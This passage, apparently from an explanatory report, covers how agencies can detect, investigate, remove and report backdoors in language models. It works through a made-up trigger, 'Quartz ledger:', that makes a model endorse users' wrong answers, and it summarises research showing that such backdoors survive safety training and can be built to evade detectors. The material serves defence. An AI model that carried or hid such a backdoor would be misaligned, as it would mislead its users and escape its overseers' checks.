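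However, if the central laboratory missed a backdoor, every agency would receive the backdoored model with the laboratory's approval. An attacker who obtained the laboratory's detectors could train a model to evade them, as Khilar did with one method. A central team won't normally see each agency's fine-tunes, serving code or secret project names.

In-house work also builds knowledge that an agency will need when something goes wrong. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that when the US Army licenses an analysis system from Palantir, the military has less reason to develop the skills to understand and reduce the system's risks. An agency that only receives a certificate from a central laboratory could come to depend on the laboratory in the same way.

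Having a central laboratory test the delivered model uses scarce staff and computing better than having each agency test it, provided that the laboratory gives agencies its methods and error rates as well as its verdict. Each agency still needs a small team of its own to check the file, examine local changes and read the alerts. The agencies that a backdoor would harm most should also run at least one detector that the central laboratory does not use.

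## What should be done when a detector raises an alarm?

When a detector raises an alarm, staff should investigate before they decide whether to keep the model. They should save the model, try to make the suspected trigger work on an offline copy, and find out where the behaviour came from. Further training may not repair the model, because it can leave the backdoor working.

Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a small question-answering model for an agency, the model behaves like Khilar's, and a scan with Khilar's method ranks "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens. The agency does not yet know about the phrase "Quartz ledger:" or its effect.

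### Save the model and the logs

Staff first copy everything that affects the model's output, including the weights, any adapter, the token list, the system prompt, the serving code and the sampling settings. They record the hash of each file, store the copies where nobody can overwrite them, and stop any automatic deletion of logs. If someone reinstalls the model before they copy these files, the agency may never learn whether the file on the server differed from the one it had approved.

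Only a few people should know about the alarm at this stage. Whoever planted the backdoor may work for the agency or the contractor, and if they learned of the alarm, they could delete records or stop using the trigger. Meanwhile, the agency can withdraw the model's permission to run commands or change files.

### Test the candidate trigger

The test machine should have no connection to live systems, because the backdoor may make the model take an action. Staff then need phrases that contain "ledger". They can search the contractor's training data and the prompt logs for them, or let the model generate text and see what it writes around the word.

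The test questions have to give the payload a chance to appear. Here the payload is agreement with the user's wrong guess, so a tester who asks for the capital of Peru without suggesting a city will probably get "Lima" even with the trigger present. Staff should also try each phrase in several positions in the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that one backdoored Llama model gave the payload on 33 of 50 prompts with the trigger at the start and on only 9 with it at the end, though the paper concludes that position hardly matters.

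The model gets about 12 per cent of ordinary questions wrong, or 6 in 50. A harmless phrase would produce 12 or more errors in 50 by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. If staff try 200 phrases, they should therefore expect about three false leads. They can rule out most of these by repeating the test with new questions.

Suppose "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the wrong guess on 49 of 50 questions, while "ledger" alone and "Quartz tally:" have no visible effect. The agency then has a working trigger. If no phrase works, the alarm remains unresolved, because the scan can also detect traces of a backdoor that no longer works.

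### Compare versions

Staff next run the same questions, with and without the phrase, on every related model they have.

| Which models respond to the phrase? | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The base model and everything made from it | The base model's developer, and other models built on it |
| Only versions after a certain date | The training data and file handling for the first affected version |
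| Only the compressed or compiled file | The conversion step |
| Only the file on the server, whose hash differs from the approved one | Whoever had access to the server |
| The live service, but not the same file offline | The system prompt and serving code |

In this case, the base model and the previous version both answer "Lima", so staff examine the latest fine-tuning. They also search the prompt logs for "Quartz ledger:" to find out who has used it and what the model answered.

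### Was it planted?

Staff find that an eighth of the examples in the contractor's data begin with "Quartz ledger:" and give the user's guess as the correct answer. An export error could have caused this, though it looks deliberate. If every record from one database began with that heading, and a script copied the wrong column into the answer field, the model would learn the same rule. Staff should therefore trace the records to their source and ask who prepared them.

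A hidden trigger can also be a *watermark*, which a developer adds to prove ownership of a model. Rachapudi and colleagues point out that these watermarks work like backdoors, except that the secret trigger produces a reply about licensing. The vendor may be able to confirm that the trigger is a watermark, but the agency may still not want it in its model.

Staff may not recognise a trigger they have recovered from an image model. Reese and colleagues describe a tool that uses an image generator to make recovered triggers easier to interpret. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. For one network, 92 per cent recognised the clownfish, but only 3 per cent recognised the apple, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

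The agency can act before it determines whether anyone planted the trigger phrase deliberately, because anyone who learns the phrase can exploit it, even if it is a natural trojan. Intent matters more for deciding whom to investigate and which of the contractor's other models to examine.

### Restrict, replace or keep the model?

The agency can go back to the previous version, which doesn't respond to the phrase, then correct the data and repeat the fine-tuning. This is much safer than training the compromised model further. If there is no clean earlier version, the agency needs a replacement, which must pass its own examination.

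The choice is harder when staff have an alarm but no working trigger. Let *q* be the probability that the model has a backdoor, *L* the expected loss if a backdoored model stays in use during the investigation, and *W* the cost of withdrawing the model for that time. Withdrawal makes sense if

*qL* > *W*.

Suppose 200 people would each lose two hours a day for ten working days, so that *W* is 4,000 hours. If *q* is 15 per cent, as in the earlier example of a flagged model, *L* must exceed about 26,700 hours to justify withdrawal. *L* might not be that high for a model that summarises public news, but it easily could be for one that writes code for a weapon system.

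Restricting the model often prevents more loss, relative to the disruption it causes, than withdrawing it entirely. If taking away the model's tools prevented 80 per cent of the possible loss and caused 10 per cent of the disruption of full withdrawal, it would be worthwhile whenever *L* exceeded about 3,300 hours. The agency could also limit the model to low-risk work or check its answers against a second model.

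With weekly fine-tunes and a 5 per cent false positive rate, an organisation would have two or three false alarms a year. Withdrawing the model each time would take up about 10,000 hours a year at the rate above, and staff might start ignoring alarms or stop running the scan.

### Why more training is not a safe default

Training changes a model to reduce its errors on the examples it receives. If none of them contains "Quartz ledger:", training does not directly push the model to change its response to that phrase.

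The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in language models, including the one triggered by the year 2024, and found that the backdoors could survive standard safety training. An agency that retrains a model after an unexplained alarm can't check whether a backdoor remains, as the researchers did, because it doesn't know the trigger.

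Later experiments with other models had similar results. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored copies of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 84 to 58 per cent with one trigger, from 93 to 88 with another, and from 78 to 24 with a third. Without a trigger, the same models failed to refuse only 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests, so they would have appeared well behaved in an ordinary safety test.

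Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained a backdoored Llama model on about 84 million tokens of clean text, and its backdoors worked as well as before. Clean training sometimes helps, as it slowly did against the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues, but the agency can't count on this, or measure the effect on a backdoor whose trigger it hasn't found.

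Training against a partial trigger can also be misleading. Staff might know only the token "ledger" and train the model to answer correctly whenever a prompt contains it. Khilar's training data already included correct answers after "Safety ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", yet the full phrase still triggered the backdoor almost every time because the model had learned to distinguish it from similar phrases. Staff who then tested other phrases containing "ledger" would wrongly conclude that they had removed the backdoor.

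### Removal methods for classifiers

TrojAI measured removal with a score called *Fidelity*. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the clean accuracies, then

Fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀.

A perfect repair has a Fidelity of 1. Suppose the Peru model starts with an attack success rate of 0.98 and a clean accuracy of 0.88. One repair lowers these to 0.10 and 0.80. Another lowers the attack success rate only to 0.18 but leaves clean accuracy at 0.88. Both repairs have a Fidelity of 0.82, so an organisation should look at attack success rate and clean accuracy separately.

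*Selective Amnesia*, developed by a TrojAI team, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its normal task. It then retrains the model on that task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, the method did better than leading earlier defences on image and language tasks.

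Another team used *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears in the final layer of a thoroughly trained classifier. Each class gets its own direction, and the directions spread out evenly, so three classes would be 120 degrees apart. The team found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. Their method replaces the final layer with a perfectly symmetrical one, freezes it, and retrains the rest of the network on a little clean data, which need not come from the original training set.

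The method doesn't transfer directly to text generation. Spreading *K* directions evenly in this way requires at least *K* − 1 dimensions, so a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens would need activation vectors with at least 49,151 numbers, far more than such models have.

TrojAI's results for language models were much weaker than its best results for images. For LLMs, Fidelity uses the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in place of clean accuracy. On the leaderboard in late 2024, the best LLM entry scored 0.52, and its repaired models still gave the payload on 66 per cent of triggered inputs on average. On images, a network that corrected a classifier's activations while the classifier ran scored at least 0.94.

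### Removal methods for language models

Several newer methods plant something in the model and then remove it, with the aim of removing the original backdoor too. Iwahana and colleagues plant a *dummy backdoor* with a trigger they choose and the same payload as the suspected backdoor. They then train the model to respond properly to the dummy trigger.

The idea is that different triggers for the same payload use some of the same internal machinery. To test this, they measured the average change that a trigger *t* causes in the activations at layer *l*,

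*c*ₗ(*t*) = average of [*h*ₗ(*x* with *t*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)],

over 50 prompts *x*. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For different types, such as a nonsense word and Shakespearean style, it was often 0.6 to 0.8.

The defender has to know the payload, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. The Peru agency knows both the payload and one trigger, so it could train against "Quartz ledger:" directly and hope to suppress other triggers for the same behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

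BackFlush, a method from Rachapudi and colleagues, uses ordinary science questions instead of a second backdoor. It teaches the model the answers, then makes it unlearn them by pushing its internal representation of those questions in the opposite direction. Training on other questions protects the model's normal abilities. The detection step needs a clean model for comparison, although Rachapudi and colleagues call the method knowledge-free.

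BackFlush also preserved the developers' watermarks, which the team counts as an advantage. But if those watermarks work like backdoors, a malicious trigger built the same way might also survive.

Bouger and colleagues studied when removing one backdoor also removes others. They used six models from three families, with eight backdoors that changed the language, the mood or the capitalisation of the output, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

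In a model whose French and German backdoors dated from pretraining, removing either one removed the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one, but the two backdoors that produce fixed sentences hardly responded to the removal of other kinds. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed replies, so it could help with the backdoors that this method tends to leave behind.

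Removing one backdoor also removed another when the repairs for the two changed the model's activations by similar amounts in the same places. Bouger and colleagues could measure this only because they knew every trigger, so a defender can't use the measurement to confirm that an unknown backdoor has gone. Each of the eight triggers was three unusual words in a row, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

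The Iwahana figures in this table are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the others cover several models.

| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success rate | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on refusals, tested by Iwahana and colleagues | Harmful requests with refusals | From 78–93% to 24–88% | Slightly higher |
| Dummy backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues | Knowledge of the payload | From 78–93% to 1–7% | Slightly higher |
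| BackFlush, Rachapudi and colleagues | Clean questions and a clean comparison model | From 93–99% to about 1% | Perplexity rose from 5.5–5.8 to 6.1–7.3 (lower is better) |
| Unlearning one trigger, Bouger and colleagues | One known trigger, or one the defender plants | Often near zero for related backdoors, near 100% for fixed sentences | Little change |
| *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, which deletes 0.1% of neurons | Harmful requests, to find trigger-like words | Over 95% lower than before | About 97% retained |

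The performance results are less consistent than they appear in the table. On a Mistral model, the dummy method lowered the helpfulness score by about 13 per cent for one backdoor, from 4.63 to 4.04 out of 10. The description of BackFlush also gives inconsistent model sizes. The text lists Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion parameters, while the results table lists 8 and 7 billion.

### Can anyone confirm that the backdoor has gone?

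The researchers measured all of these attack success rates on triggers they had planted themselves. The Peru agency can measure the rate for "Quartz ledger:", but not for a second trigger it hasn't found, so it can't calculate Fidelity for the whole model.

Even a low measured success rate may not be safe. Iwahana and colleagues tested each trigger on 99 prompts, so their result of 1 per cent means the trigger still worked on one of them. An attacker who could use such a trigger 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

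Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Existing methods can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that the model is clean afterwards. An organisation should therefore try to remove a backdoor only when it has no clean version of the model to return to, and should keep the repaired model under restrictions.

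### Telling the vendor and other users

In the Peru case, the agency can share the phrase, the file's hash and 50 questions about capital cities, which are all anyone needs to reproduce the problem. It should send these to the contractor's security office, not to the people who prepared the data, since one of them may be responsible. Other users of the same file need the warning too.

If the trigger is a secret project name, staff can look for an unclassified string that sets off the same payload. One may exist, because backdoored models often respond to more than one trigger. Someone with authority over the secret should check that the substitute doesn't hint at the original. Sending a hash of the project name would give little protection, because anyone with a list of likely names could hash each one and compare.

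If the model was trained on classified data, the weights have to stay inside the network, since the model might reproduce some of that data. Staff can test the vendor's original model instead. If it also responds to the trigger, they can report the problem using that model and public questions. If only the agency's version responds, the problem probably did not come from the vendor's original, and the warning matters more to anyone who received the agency's version.

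When an agency's use of the model is secret, a central government laboratory can send the report on the agency's behalf. Staff should write new test prompts, because real ones could reveal what the agency does with the model.

The agency also has to decide how soon to release the trigger. Other users need it to search their logs, but a widely known trigger is easier to exploit. The agency could first send them the hash of the affected file and advise them to restrict the model, then give the trigger to security staff who need it.

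A false report could drive away the vendor's customers and lead other agencies to withdraw a sound model. Any report should therefore state exactly what staff observed. "A scan ranked this token first" is much weaker evidence than "this phrase changed 49 of 50 answers". If the alarm turns out to be false, everyone who received the warning should also receive the correction.
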